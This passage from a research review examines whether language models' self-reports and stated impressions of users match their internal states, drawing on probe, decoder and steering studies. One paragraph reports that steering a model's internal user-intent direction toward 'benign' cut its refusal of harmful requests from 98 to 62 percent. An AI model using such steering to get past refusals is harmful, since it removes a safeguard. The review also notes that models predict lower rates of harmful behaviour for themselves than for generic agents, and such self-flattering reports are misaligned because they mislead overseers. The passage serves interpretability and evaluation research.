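The self-reports also disagreed with one another. Contreras asked about the same tendencies in two formats, as statements to agree or disagree with and as short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings in one format were unrelated to their rankings in the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. The questions therefore lack what Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity, even without comparing the answers to behaviour.

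The responsiveness result is a reason for caution about using models as judges. If a single quality accounted for all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was only 0.18. With 25 models, the shortfall could be chance, but it could also mean that self-reports and judge models' ratings both reflect an idea of what a good assistant sounds like that people don't share. In that case, a researcher who validated self-reports only against another model's ratings would mistake a shared bias for validity.

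Contreras compared models with one another, so his results don't show whether a model can predict how its own behaviour changes from one situation to the next. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and discrimination. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, for each academic subject, and then asked the model to predict those rates. A model with useful self-knowledge should at least predict higher rates for the subjects in which it gives up correct answers more often.

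When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04 on average. The correlation rose to 0.22 when they were asked which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, and to 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions.

Even the better predictions contained little that was specific to the model. When the researchers showed the test questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's behaviour just as well (0.28). The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). A model's own answers fitted its behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, and that asking about "you" adds almost no information.

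The word does change the rates that models predict. When a high rate would be harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. This resembles the attribution gating that Plisiecki and colleagues found when models rated distress statements as themselves and as a typical human.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on *The Personality Illusion*, qualify its conclusion in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They point out that broad personality traits predict specific actions only weakly in humans too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a person's intention to do a specific thing in a specific setting predict behaviour better, with a correlation of around 0.47. *The Personality Illusion* also asked its questions in one conversation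 and tested behaviour in another.

The researchers therefore asked 11 models both kinds of question, then immediately gave them a behavioural task in the same conversation. Before a card game, for instance, they asked a specific question about whether the model intended to play carefully in that game. Each model did each task about 54 times under slightly different settings, and the researchers correlated answers with behaviour across those runs.

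The specific questions predicted behaviour on three of the four tasks, with correlations of 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The pooled correlation of 0.40 is similar to results with people. For questions about broad traits, the correlations on the same tasks were only 0.06 or 0.07. Averaged over all the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a result for one model is a poor predictor of another's.

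On the fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. In runs where a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with their theory, because research on people has found similar reversals. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a negative correlation that the theory predicts is evidence for validity. But an auditor who took the stated intentions at face value would wrongly conclude that the runs with stronger intentions were less biased.

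The agreement on the other tasks may come partly from the conversation. The model had its earlier answers in context when it began the task, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt whichever policy the questions described. When they moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias. Sycophantic behaviour was also inconsistent between conversations, so no answer from another conversation could have predicted it well. They suggest that self-reports predict behaviour across conversations only when something stable, such as an association learned in training, influences both.

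### How far this applies to reports about users

None of these studies compares a model's answer to "What is your impression of me?" with how it then treats that user. The low correlations for models' own traits might also understate the validity of reports about users. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a tendency such as sycophancy exists only in the model's weights, as a pattern across many situations, and that no single hidden state contains it. But a hidden state can contain an impression of the current user when the model answers. A question about this user in this conversation is also much closer to Kocielnik and colleagues' specific questions than to a personality test.

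A model that has just called its user "warm" might write friendlier replies because the word is now in the conversation. A researcher can avoid this by making two copies of the conversation, asking for the model's impression of the user in one and observing its behaviour in the other.

The favourable bias probably carries over, because it already appears in answers about users. A bias of the same size for every user would not lower the correlations in these studies, because correlations ignore the overall level of the answers. But it would matter to someone who reads a single answer to find out whether the model has a low opinion of them.

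Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with other models would also be worth repeating for impressions of users. Several models could judge the same messages, and researchers could check whether each model's answers match its own probe readings and treatment of users better than they match another model's. If Llama's answers predicted OLMo's hidden states as well as they predicted Llama's, they would reflect a reading of the message that both models share. Deas and McKeown's self-consistency scores can't distinguish a shared reading from one specific to the model, because each model judged only the messages it had written.

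## Reading the impression from the model's internal activity

Llama-3.1 8B nearly always answers "warm" when a user asks for its impression of them. But Deas and McKeown could predict from the model's internal activity whether a message came from a warm or a cold character, and they concluded that probes measure impressions more reliably than asking the model does. Other researchers have compared the two methods on users' age, gender and race. One group has taken the opposite approach and trained its probes on the model's own answers.

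### Building the probes

In each layer of a language model, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's numbers separately. Deas and McKeown ran the invented messages back through the model that had written them and stored the MLP's numbers at every layer. They labelled each message with the trait they had requested, so a message from a "friendly" user counted as warm. At each layer, they then fitted separate logistic regressions, called probes, for warmth and competence. Of the 274,830 messages per model, 273,790 had a warmth label, because the remaining requests named only a competence trait.

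The researchers tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation. They split the messages into five parts, trained a probe on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. They found similar trends with two other sets of internal numbers, the outputs of the attention step and the running total that each layer passes to the next.

A probe could do well just by picking up vocabulary. To check for this, Deas and McKeown trained the same kind of classifier on a "bag of words", a count of the words in each message that ignores their order. The probes beat this baseline at most layers in all three models. At their best layers, the probes were right about 80 to 90 percent of the time for warmth, compared with 62 to 81 percent for the models' third-person answers. For competence, the probes were right about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 60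 to 65 percent for the third-person answers. The probes' scores rose quickly over the early layers, peaked around the middle layers or earlier, and then slowly declined.

Counting words works nearly 20 points better for warmth than for competence. Llama-3.1 8B's warm characters tend to write "hello", "could" and "wondering", while its cold ones write "why", "just" and "even". Competence shows more in style, which word counts capture badly, so the probes beat the word-count baseline by more on competence.

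The warmth and competence probes also give distinct readings. Deas and McKeown applied them to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations and found weak negative correlations between the two, from −0.12 to −0.27. The correlation would be strongly positive if both probes measured general favourableness, so this is good evidence of discriminant validity. But for Llama-3.1 8B, the two readings were both high or both low for only 28 percent of the messages. The probes therefore rated most users as either warm and incompetent or cold and competent. This is odd for ordinary requests, and it may mean that probes trained on invented characters transfer imperfectly to real people.

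### Does higher accuracy make the probe a better measure?

The warmth probe was trained on about 219,000 labelled messages before each test. The prompted model received none, so it couldn't learn the boundary the researchers used between warm and cold. A fairer comparison would use the labelled messages to adjust the model's answers too. A researcher could use them to find the best cut-off for the probability of "warm", then classify messages below it as cold instead of accepting the word the model writes.

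Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate discrimination from bias, gives a rough idea of how much this could help. With *h* as the hit rate and *f* as the false-alarm rate, as before:

best accuracy ≈ Φ((z(h) − z(f)) / 2)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and Φ converts a position back into a share. The formula assumes that the model's preference for "warm" follows bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of message, and that both kinds are about equally common. For Llama-3.1 8B's first-person answers, the rates estimated earlier (over 99 percent and about 93 percent) give a best possible accuracy of 71 to 80 percent, depending on the exact value of the first rate. The model's actual accuracy was 52 percent, so much of the gap between the probe and the first-person question may come from the cut-off. Deas and McKeown calculated the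 probabilities needed to check this but published only their averages.

The probe may also score higher because it learns quirks of the test. Both methods are scored against the trait in the researchers' request, even when the message fits that trait badly, as the polite time-traveller did when the request was for a "fake" user. A probe trained on many messages from "fake" users can learn what Llama tends to write in response to that word. Each pair of traits also produced 20 messages, and the paper does not mention keeping them together when splitting the data, so the training and test sets probably contain many similar messages. A stricter test would hold out whole traits, for example by training on "friendly" and "unkind" and testing on "humane" and "evil".

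The annotators' judgments matched the requested traits most closely for Llama-3.1 8B's messages (Cohen's kappa 0.74, against 0.65 for the other two models). Deas and McKeown reasonably conclude that the models associate warmth and competence with much the same language as people do. But the annotators read the messages, so their agreement supports the labels without showing what the hidden states represent.

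Because a model computes its hidden states from the text, they contain many details of the text that the model may never use to judge anyone. The bag-of-words baseline rules out the simplest concern, that the probes only detect which words appear. But it ignores capitalization and punctuation, so a probe could beat it partly by detecting all caps or exclamation marks. Another model's hidden states would be a more demanding baseline. If OLMo's hidden states predicted the labels of Llama's messages as well as Llama's own did, the probes would be measuring something about the messages that any capable model encodes.

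A probe meant to read the model's impression of the user may instead be detecting something else, most likely the tone of the text. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour left a note calling me a selfish idiot. Could you help me write a kind reply?" The message contains hostile words, but they aren't the user's. In the training messages, the tone of the text and the character of the user almost always match, so a probe that detects tone would score as well as one that detects an impression of the user. Deas and McKeown use "impressions of users" and "impressions of prompts" interchangeably for brevity, but the distinction matters when a kind person quotes an insult, writes dialogue for a villain or pastes in an angry email. Testing the probe on such messages, with separate labels for the user and the quoted text, would show which one it follows.

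### Links to the model's replies

To answer the worry that probes may pick up information a model doesn't use, Deas and McKeown show that the probes' readings predict how the models reply. They had each model respond to the 2,000 real messages, and a much larger model, Llama-3.1 405B, rated each response from 1 to 9. They fitted a regression that predicted the ratings from the two probe readings and the lengths of the message and response. A second regression predicted how many hedging terms each response contained.

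The table converts their coefficients into more familiar quantities. Each figure compares a message to which the probe assigns probability 1 with one to which it assigns 0, so typical messages differ by less.

| Model | Odds of a higher rating, warm against cold | Odds of a higher rating, competent against incompetent | Hedging terms, competent against incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2.9 times | 2.5 times | 65% fewer |
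| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 69% fewer |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.1 times | 1.4 times | 50% fewer |

All of these relationships are statistically significant. Warmer readings went with fewer hedging terms in Llama-3.2 1B but more in OLMo-2.

The differences look smaller without the regression. Llama-3.1 8B's responses averaged 7.99 for users whom the probe classed as warm and 7.72 for those it classed as cold. The corresponding averages for competence were 7.78 and 7.70, and neither difference was significant. Responses to "incompetent" users contained slightly more hedging terms in all three models, but not significantly. The text of the paper's appendix reverses the direction of this difference, although its figures agree with the regression. The count also includes "peacock" terms, a category of puffery, so it doesn't measure uncertainty alone.

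A correlation between the reading and the response doesn't show that one produces the other. A vague, misspelt request is harder to answer well, whoever wrote it, and a question about a medical symptom calls for more hedging than a question about spelling. The regressions adjust for length but not for clarity or subject. The rating model may also score replies to rude messages lower for reasons unrelated to the impression. Deas and McKeown did not test whether the impression affects the response, which would require keeping the message fixed, steering the model along the probe's direction and rating the new responses.

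The same caution applies to the lower readings for African American Language described earlier. The researchers took 400 tweets, half of them in the English of white Americans, and used a separate classifier to estimate how strongly each tweet reflected the dialect. Llama-3.1 8B's probe readings tended to be lower when this estimate was higher, with correlations of −0.32 for warmth and −0.52 for competence.

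The training messages may help to explain why the competence gap is so large. When the researchers asked for incompetent users, the models wrote informally, with words such as "gonna" and "aight", and some features of this style also occur in African American Language. A probe trained on such messages would give lower competence readings to messages in the dialect. The association still comes from the model, because the model itself gave incompetent characters this style. But the association might affect only how the model writes fictional characters, not how it treats real speakers of the dialect.

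Tweets from both groups received low readings on both dimensions. Deas and McKeown suggest this is because developers filter training data towards educational text and away from casual writing. A probe trained on requests to a chatbot may also give meaningless absolute readings for tweets, which are not requests. The comparison between dialects could still be valid, since this problem would affect both sets of tweets.

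### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) compared probes and questions more directly in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, a simulated user greets the model and then makes six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mention only neutral items such as bread and water. Others mention things that people stereotypically associate with one group, such as miso soup with Asian users or trips to the mall with teenagers.

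The researchers trained their probes on opening greetings in which the user either stated their group ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or did not, which gave the probes a "no information" option. To take a reading, they added the words "I think the race of this user is", adapted for each attribute, and applied the probe to the resulting hidden state. They took this wording from Chen and colleagues, who built the 2024 dashboard. The researchers also asked the model directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, by requesting something that depended on the answer, such as a story about the user.

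When asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 percent of its answers, even in conversations full of stereotypes. By contrast, the probe for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, read "Asian" in 98.8 percent of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4 percent of neutral ones. For Llama-3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and 0 percent.

Answers to indirect questions sometimes agreed with the probes' readings. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama was asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" and wrote a scene with Korean street food and K-pop. It would therefore be wrong to take a model's refusal to guess the user's race as a sign that it had made no assumption, though the refusal may be sensible, since liking miso soup is poor evidence of race. Deas and McKeown's first-person question produces too many favourable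 answers, while asking the model to guess the user's race mostly produces no answer, so a researcher would need a different correction for each.

Stereotypes could outweigh what users said about themselves. When users said they were white but talked about interests associated with another group, Gemma's probe favoured that other group. Llama was less affected, though its probe still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations.

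During neutral conversations, the probes' age readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", although nothing in the conversation suggested a child and "no information" was an available reading. In the informal study of Llama-3.2 3B, the model's answers also defaulted to "child". Probes can evidently be skewed too, and a researcher who checks a skewed answer against a skewed probe may mistake their agreement for accuracy.

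When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards a user's stated group, that group became the most likely continuation in more than 77 percent of conversations. But when the user had not stated a group and they steered towards "no information", the models generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often in answers to indirect questions. The direction that identified "no information" in a greeting did not remove an assumption the model had already made.

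### Decoders that answer questions about hidden states

A linear probe can output only the categories in its training labels, but a decoder can answer questions about a model's hidden states in ordinary language. The decoder is a second language model that takes those hidden states as input. *LatentQA* (2024) describes a way to train one. On questions about a subject mentioned in a text, its decoder was on average 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes. It could also recover hidden instructions using only the model's internal activity on the user's message, and did so 10.8 percentage points better than GPT-4, which was given both the message and the reply.

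Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, applied this method to user models in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They needed a standard that didn't depend on asking the model about the user, so they used the assumptions behind its advice. A model that responds to "Where can I renew my driver's license?" with the address of an office in Tokyo has assumed that the user lives in Japan, which Choi and colleagues call a revealed belief. They sampled several responses, had GPT-4.1 mini judge which value of an attribute each one assumed, and averaged the results.

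To train the decoder, the researchers wrote system prompts (instructions that come before the user's first message) that each revealed one fact about a user, covering 80 attributes such as exercise habits. They kept only the examples in which the model's response reflected that fact, which left 78,964 for Llama-3.1 8B and 109,514 for the 70-billion-parameter version. They reserved six attributes, including gender and age, for testing.

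On real conversations from people who had described themselves in a survey, the decoder identified the user's gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked Llama directly. The claim that the decoder outperforms direct questioning is based on this modest advantage, which is in judging users correctly rather than in measuring the model's impression of them. If the model wrongly takes a woman for a man and advises her accordingly, a good measure of its impression should read "man". The decoder's agreement with the model's revealed belief is therefore more relevant. It was 73 percent, higher than that of a linear probe trained on users' real genders.

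Revealed beliefs also depend on the request. When the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. Requests for an obituary or the fact box of a Wikipedia biography worked better, but only for gender and only in the 8B model. For the 70B model and for the other attributes, every request they tried was heavily biased. A bias toward one answer can evidently distort responses to indirect questions as well as direct ones.

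Another difficulty is that the decoder is itself a language model. If the hidden states contain traces of a conversation about wedding dresses, it could guess "female" even if the first model had not. Choi and colleagues therefore also require control, meaning that edits that change the decoder's answer should change the model's behaviour in the same way. Decoding from a single middle layer was often good enough for reading, but reliable steering required decoding from all layers at once. The decoder also predicted the effects of edits to the model's internal circuits, a kind of change it had not encountered in training. That is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, though the researchers caution that a model's true representation of a user "may not even be a well-defined object".

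In a follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder first reduces the hidden state to a small number of active concepts, and the decoder must answer from those. This method outperformed both direct prompting and the earlier kind of decoder, and it revealed information that models did not report about themselves, including their use of hints. It also makes it easier to check which concepts an answer is based on, but the decoder could still guess that a user is female from a concept such as dressmaking.

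### Treating the model's answers as its beliefs

Holmov and colleagues instead argue that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth, so a probe needs a label that comes from the model itself. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses the averaged multiple-choice answers described earlier as that label. They call the resulting distribution for each attribute, such as 70 percent male and 30 percent female, the model's belief.

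The method then uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and changes the weights of neither. The teacher processes the conversation. The student receives only a question about the user, such as which gender is most likely. A matrix **A** compresses the teacher's hidden state *h* from 4,096 numbers to 128, and a second matrix **B** adds the compressed version to the student's hidden state *s*:

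v = **A**h

s′ = s + **B**v

Training adjusts **A** and **B** until the student's answers match the belief distribution as closely as possible. The student never receives the conversation, so any information about it that helps the student answer correctly must come through the 128 numbers in *v*. The researchers can read *v* with an ordinary probe or change it to steer the model. They trained the matrices on about 50,000 conversations and adversarial prompts.

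Compression made the probes only slightly worse at reading the impression. For Llama-3.1 8B, probes scored 0.67 out of 1 on the 128 numbers, compared with 0.70 on the full hidden state and 0.32 on random numbers. Compression made a far greater difference to steering. The table shows how often the model's multiple-choice answer changed to the target value.

| Model | Steering with *v* (%) | Steering with the full hidden state (%) | Random direction (%) |
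|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 78 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 44 | 21 | 15 |

The middle column matters for Deas and McKeown's argument. The full hidden state is slightly better for reading the model's answers, but directions taken from it change those answers only slightly more often than random directions do. In a stricter comparison for OLMo-3, they did not reliably outperform random directions. A direction can therefore separate two kinds of user well and still have little effect on the model.

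As described earlier, the 78 percent figure is limited because the training rewarded *v* for reproducing these same answers and because steering also changed answers about other attributes 37 percent of the time. If a researcher changes the user's apparent income and the model's answer about education changes too, the researcher can't easily tell whether income or education caused a new reply.

Llama-3.1 8B refused 98 percent of a set of harmful requests. When Holmov and colleagues steered its internal representation of the user's intent from "adversarial" towards "benign", without changing the requests, the rate fell to 62 percent. Steering in random directions reduced it to 87 percent, as did steering the representation of the user's gender. So about 11 of the 36 percentage points could come from disturbing the model at all, while about 25 seem specific to the intent direction.

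It is less certain that this direction represents the user. More than half of the training texts were adversarial prompts written to make models misbehave, so the average "adversarial" state may represent a dangerous request as much as a malicious person. Steering away from it could make the request look harmless to the model, and the test with gender doesn't rule this out. The intent direction was also nearly identical to those for trust in AI, tolerance of errors and friendliness, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. The model may have one broad distinction between good and bad interactions, which the researchers' questions split into four. The researchers could separate the person from the request by comparing the model's internal activity when a previously hostile user and a previously friendly one ask the same harmless question.

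Holmov and colleagues also provide the main evidence against probes trained on artificial cues. They trained probes in the style of *Reading Between the Prompts*, on requests that began with a declaration such as "I don't have much money." The probes' scores fell from almost perfect to around 0.4 on natural conversations, little better than the 0.34 or so expected from guessing. Probes trained on the models' own answers scored 0.70 to 0.72 on natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the requests with declarations.

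Each kind of probe therefore does best on the kind of label it was trained on, and the scores of probes trained on the models' answers drop less when the test changes. The original probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* might have done better, because they read the hidden state after an added sentence about the user, a step that Holmov and colleagues don't mention for their version. Still, a perfect score on self-introductions is poor evidence that a probe will work on people who don't introduce themselves.

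Different models' answers also have much in common. Holmov and colleagues rotated one model's compressed user states to line up with another's, then applied the second model's probe to them. In conversations where the two models normally disagreed, the probe gave the first model's answer 53 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a random rotation. Much of what these methods capture may be a way of reading users that all three models share, with a smaller part specific to each.

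### Which should correct the other?

Deas and McKeown use the probe to correct the report, because the model's answer about a message often doesn't match the trait behind that message. Holmov and colleagues instead judge the probe by whether it matches the report. Under this approach, if the model's averaged answers classify a user as hostile and a probe classifies them as friendly, the probe is wrong by definition.

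That definition fails when the answers don't vary. Suppose a researcher applied Belief Self-Distillation to Llama-3.2 1B with the question "What is your impression of me?" The model writes "warm" for every user, so a student could reproduce the answer without any information about the conversation. The compressed state would match the answers perfectly, but the researcher would learn nothing from it about any distinctions the hidden state contains.

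This problem appears in a milder form in the actual data. Llama-3.1 8B's averaged answers put 94 percent of conversations in the "university" category for education, and Holmov and colleagues found that the average compressed state corresponds to a default user who is male, European and middle-income. Answers to the different versions of a question also matched the majority answer only 72 to 78 percent of the time, averaged across attributes. Averaging makes the answers steadier, but it doesn't remove a default that the different versions share. The answers are a more convincing standard for the user's intent, where agreement was 92 to 95 percent.

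Deas and McKeown's labels come from outside the model's judgement of the message, so a skewed answer can't corrupt them. But the labels describe the character that a researcher requested, so a probe could recover that character perfectly and still miss the impression that shapes the reply. If the probe's output is "incompetent" for a user writing in African American Language and the averaged answers favour "competent", we can't tell from the labels which one determines how the model treats that user.

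The two positions differ less in practice than in principle. Deas and McKeown's strongest evidence is against asking the model a first-person question that it must answer with one of two words. Holmov and colleagues avoid several causes of that method's failure by asking about "this user", rotating the answer options and keeping their probabilities. When Deas and McKeown asked Llama-3.1 8B about an unnamed author, its answers on warmth were 81 percent accurate, at the lower end of the range for their best warmth probes. A better question might close much of the remaining gap between asking and probing.

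To decide the remaining cases, a researcher could collect messages for which the probe and the averaged answers disagree, record how the model treats those users, and check which reading predicts the treatment. The researcher could then steer the model along each reading's direction, leaving the text unchanged, to test whether either direction influences the treatment. None of these studies has run that comparison. If only the probe's direction changed the replies, the model's report would need correcting, while if only the direction based on the answers did, the probe would have been measuring some other property of the text. The result might differ between attributes, since a model could answer freely about a user's mood but refuse to discuss their race.

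Reading a model's impression of a user from its internal activity requires access to its hidden states, which outsiders have only for open models. Zhong and colleagues found that frontier models treat some recognised AI researchers differently, and that models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. For closed models such as Claude, independent researchers can study these behaviours only through what the model writes, including its answers to questions about the user.

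## How asking the question changes what is measured

A question about the user is new text for the model to process. If it changes the hidden state, the answer may describe the changed state accurately and still be wrong about the state the researcher wanted to measure. Psychologists use the term reactivity for cases where measuring something changes it.

Asking people to report their emotions can change those emotions. For *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) had 112 people count backwards from five-digit numbers while sensors recorded their heart activity and circulation. An evaluator criticised some of them while acting annoyed and incompetent, which was meant to provoke anger, and criticised others in a warm tone, which was meant to cause shame. The rest worked alone at a computer without criticism. Half the participants rated their emotions before and after the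 task. The other half answered the same number of questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam.

The researchers then compared everyone's bodily responses during a second, neutral task. In the anger condition, cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute) had risen five times as much in people who answered questions about technology as in people who reported their emotions. Resistance in the blood vessels fell in the technology group and rose in the emotion group. Reporting emotions had no significant effect on either measure in the shame condition or among people who received no criticism. The two anger groups had only 18 and 17 people, and observers who watched the videos did not rate the anger and shame conditions differently, so the experiment is better evidence that reactivity occurs than of how large it usually is.

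Without the webcam questions as a control, the difference could have come from the interruption or from filling in any questionnaire. A test of reactivity needs a control condition that differs from the measurement condition only in the act of measuring. Martorell and Bianchi trace this principle to a 1949 paper by the psychologist Richard Solomon.

Comparing the same conversation with and without the question is easier with a language model than with a person, because a researcher can copy the conversation and ask the question in only one copy. The question then can't affect the original conversation, but it can still affect the hidden state from which the model answers.

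### The "Don't Ask" experiments

Martorell and Bianchi used copied conversations to test whether models' ratings of their own states track those states. Eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Sixty of the topics were everyday, such as repairing a tap, and the other 40 were meant to bring out a particular state, such as boredom.

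After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy, "Hey, could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They told it to reply with only the number. They used separate copies to ask how interested, focused and impulsive it was. The ratings are the probability-weighted averages described earlier.

For each of the four states, they also built a probe from the difference between a model's hidden states under two opposing instructions, such as to be interested and to be bored. They took readings at three main points:

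- Before the question, averaged over the model's latest reply.
- After the question, at the token where the model starts its answer.
- After an ordinary message, at the token where the model starts its next reply in the original conversation.

The last reading is the control. Like the reading after the question, it comes at the start of a reply to a new user message, but that message doesn't ask for a rating.

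The table gives averages across the eight models. The middle columns show how many standard deviations the rating moves when the probe reading rises by one standard deviation, after the researchers removed any trend shared across turns. The last column shows how far the question moved the probe reading from the control, in standard deviations of the control readings.

| State | Link before the question | Link after the question | Link after an ordinary message | Shift caused by the question |
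|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −2.81 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 | −5.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | −1.10 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 | +2.96 |

Before the question, the link between probe and rating was positive and statistically significant in 13 of the 32 combinations of eight models and four states. In those 13, the probe explained an average of 2.0 percent of the rating's variance within conversations. After the question, the link was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and the average was 13.6 percent. Including only significant results exaggerates both averages. Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained an average of 1.0 percent of the variance before the question and 8.4 percent after it.

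Noise in the ratings can't explain this gap, because both sides of the comparison use the same ratings. Martorell and Bianchi also read the probe at only the first token of the latest reply, and the links with the ratings were still weak, from 0.02 to 0.14. The gap therefore doesn't come from using a single token after the question and a whole reply before it.

Ratings and readings also moved in opposite directions over the conversation. Between the first turn and the tenth, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points while the happiness reading taken before the question fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Interest and focus followed the same pattern. A researcher who relied on the ratings would conclude that the models became happier, although the probes suggest that their replies became less happy.

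### What the question changes

Across the 32 combinations, asking about the model's state shifted the matching probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking how long or how formal the last response was shifted the readings by similar amounts and, on average, in the same directions. People's bodies, by contrast, responded differently to questions about emotions than to questions about webcams. In the models, the shift seems to come from being asked for a rating, whatever the rating is about.

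The demand for a single digit may explain much of the shift in the probe readings. To create the "bored" side of the interest probe, the researchers instructed models to keep their responses minimal. A one-digit answer is also a minimal response, so the probe could read "bored" when a model is about to give one, even if nothing we would call interest has changed. Interest also shifted more than any other state. Asking about feelings in a way that allowed a full answer would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of asking.

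The rating questions also changed which conversations had the higher readings. This is a bigger problem than a uniform shift, which would leave correlations unchanged. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies correlated at 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state. Readings after the question correlated with the control readings at only 0.00 to 0.17, although both followed the same reply. In the typical combination, readings after the question also varied only a fifth as much as the control readings.

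A probe reading taken after the question still contains information about the answer. The happiness rating had a link of 0.33 with the happiness probe when the probe was read after the happiness question, but only 0.07 when it was read after the question about length. The question may produce a new state that the model then reports, or the probe may detect the number the model is about to write. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge the second possibility, since the reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating. In either case, a reading taken after the question is a poor substitute for one taken before it.

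Asking the model how it had felt "while writing your last response" barely strengthened the link between its report and the reading of its internal state taken before the question. The increase was at most 0.05, and the link never exceeded 0.11.

### Steering the ratings

The ratings depend on the models' internal activity. Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along each probe's direction during the conversation, the question and the answer. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. Switching from negative to positive steering raised happiness ratings by an average of 2.1 points and the other ratings by about one point.

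Some of these effects may not be specific to the probe's direction. In two of the models, the researchers compared the probes' directions with 20 random directions of equal size. In Llama-3.2 3B, the probe's direction had a larger effect than every random one for interest, focus and impulsivity, but not for happiness. In Llama-3.2 1B, this was true only for happiness.

They also tested, again in Llama-3.2 3B, which part of the conversation has to be steered to change the ratings. Steering only from the question onwards produced 68 to 104 percent of the full effect. Steering everything before the question changed the ratings of happiness, interest and impulsivity by no more than 0.04 points, although it moved the probe reading at the model's latest reply by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation. Focus was an exception, changing by 0.81 points out of a possible 2.75. The ratings in this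 model therefore depend mostly on what happens from the question onwards. Separate evidence is needed to establish introspective access, meaning whether a model can still draw on its earlier state when it answers.

### Ratings that track the wrong state or the wrong subject

If the ratings have discriminant validity, a happiness rating should follow the happiness probe more closely than it follows the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. Even after the question, where the links between ratings and probes were strongest, a rating followed its own probe best in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and matching them at random would give about 8.

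In Llama-3.2 3B, for example, the focus rating had a link of 0.67 with the happiness probe but 0.03 with the focus probe. A more sensitive test, which compared the size of the links as well as their order, found that ratings were linked to their own probes slightly more strongly than chance would predict.

Similarity between the probes explains little of this. Correlations between ratings of different states averaged 0.23, while those between probe readings averaged −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. The highest correlations were among ratings of happiness, interest and focus. Since all three are desirable in an assistant, the models may be basing their ratings partly on a generally favourable view of themselves, as the invented model did in the earlier example of warmth and competence. Martorell and Bianchi don't test that explanation.

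The researchers also checked whether a rating was specific to its subject. At the same points in the conversations, they asked the models for the same four ratings of the user and of "the assistant". The table shows how strongly the models' ratings of themselves were linked to their ratings of each of these two.

| State | Link with the rating of the assistant | Link with the rating of the user |
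|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Interest | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Focus | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Impulsivity | 0.31 | 0.27 |

"You" and "the assistant" should refer to the same thing, yet the model's rating of "you" was only slightly closer to its rating of "the assistant" than to its rating of the user. For focus, it was closer to the rating of the user. Some of the overlap between the ratings of "you" and the user could be accurate, because cheerful users probably get cheerful replies. But that doesn't explain the weak link between the ratings of "you" and "the assistant", which suggests that the wording affects these ratings about as much as the subject does.

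### Objections to the experiments

The probes may measure only the emotional tone of the model's replies, not any state behind them. Martorell and Bianchi accept this, but argue that a self-report is a poor measure if it fails to track even the tone of the previous reply. That is a good argument if the rating is meant to describe how the model has been behaving. It is less convincing to someone who thinks the model has a state that its replies don't express, though that person would need another way to measure the state.

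The probes could also be less accurate in long conversations, because the researchers trained them on single replies. To check, at random points in the conversations, they told the models to answer in, for example, the happiest or saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and applied the probe to the new reply. The reply meant to score higher did so in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31. The weak links before the question are therefore unlikely to be caused by probes that detect nothing.

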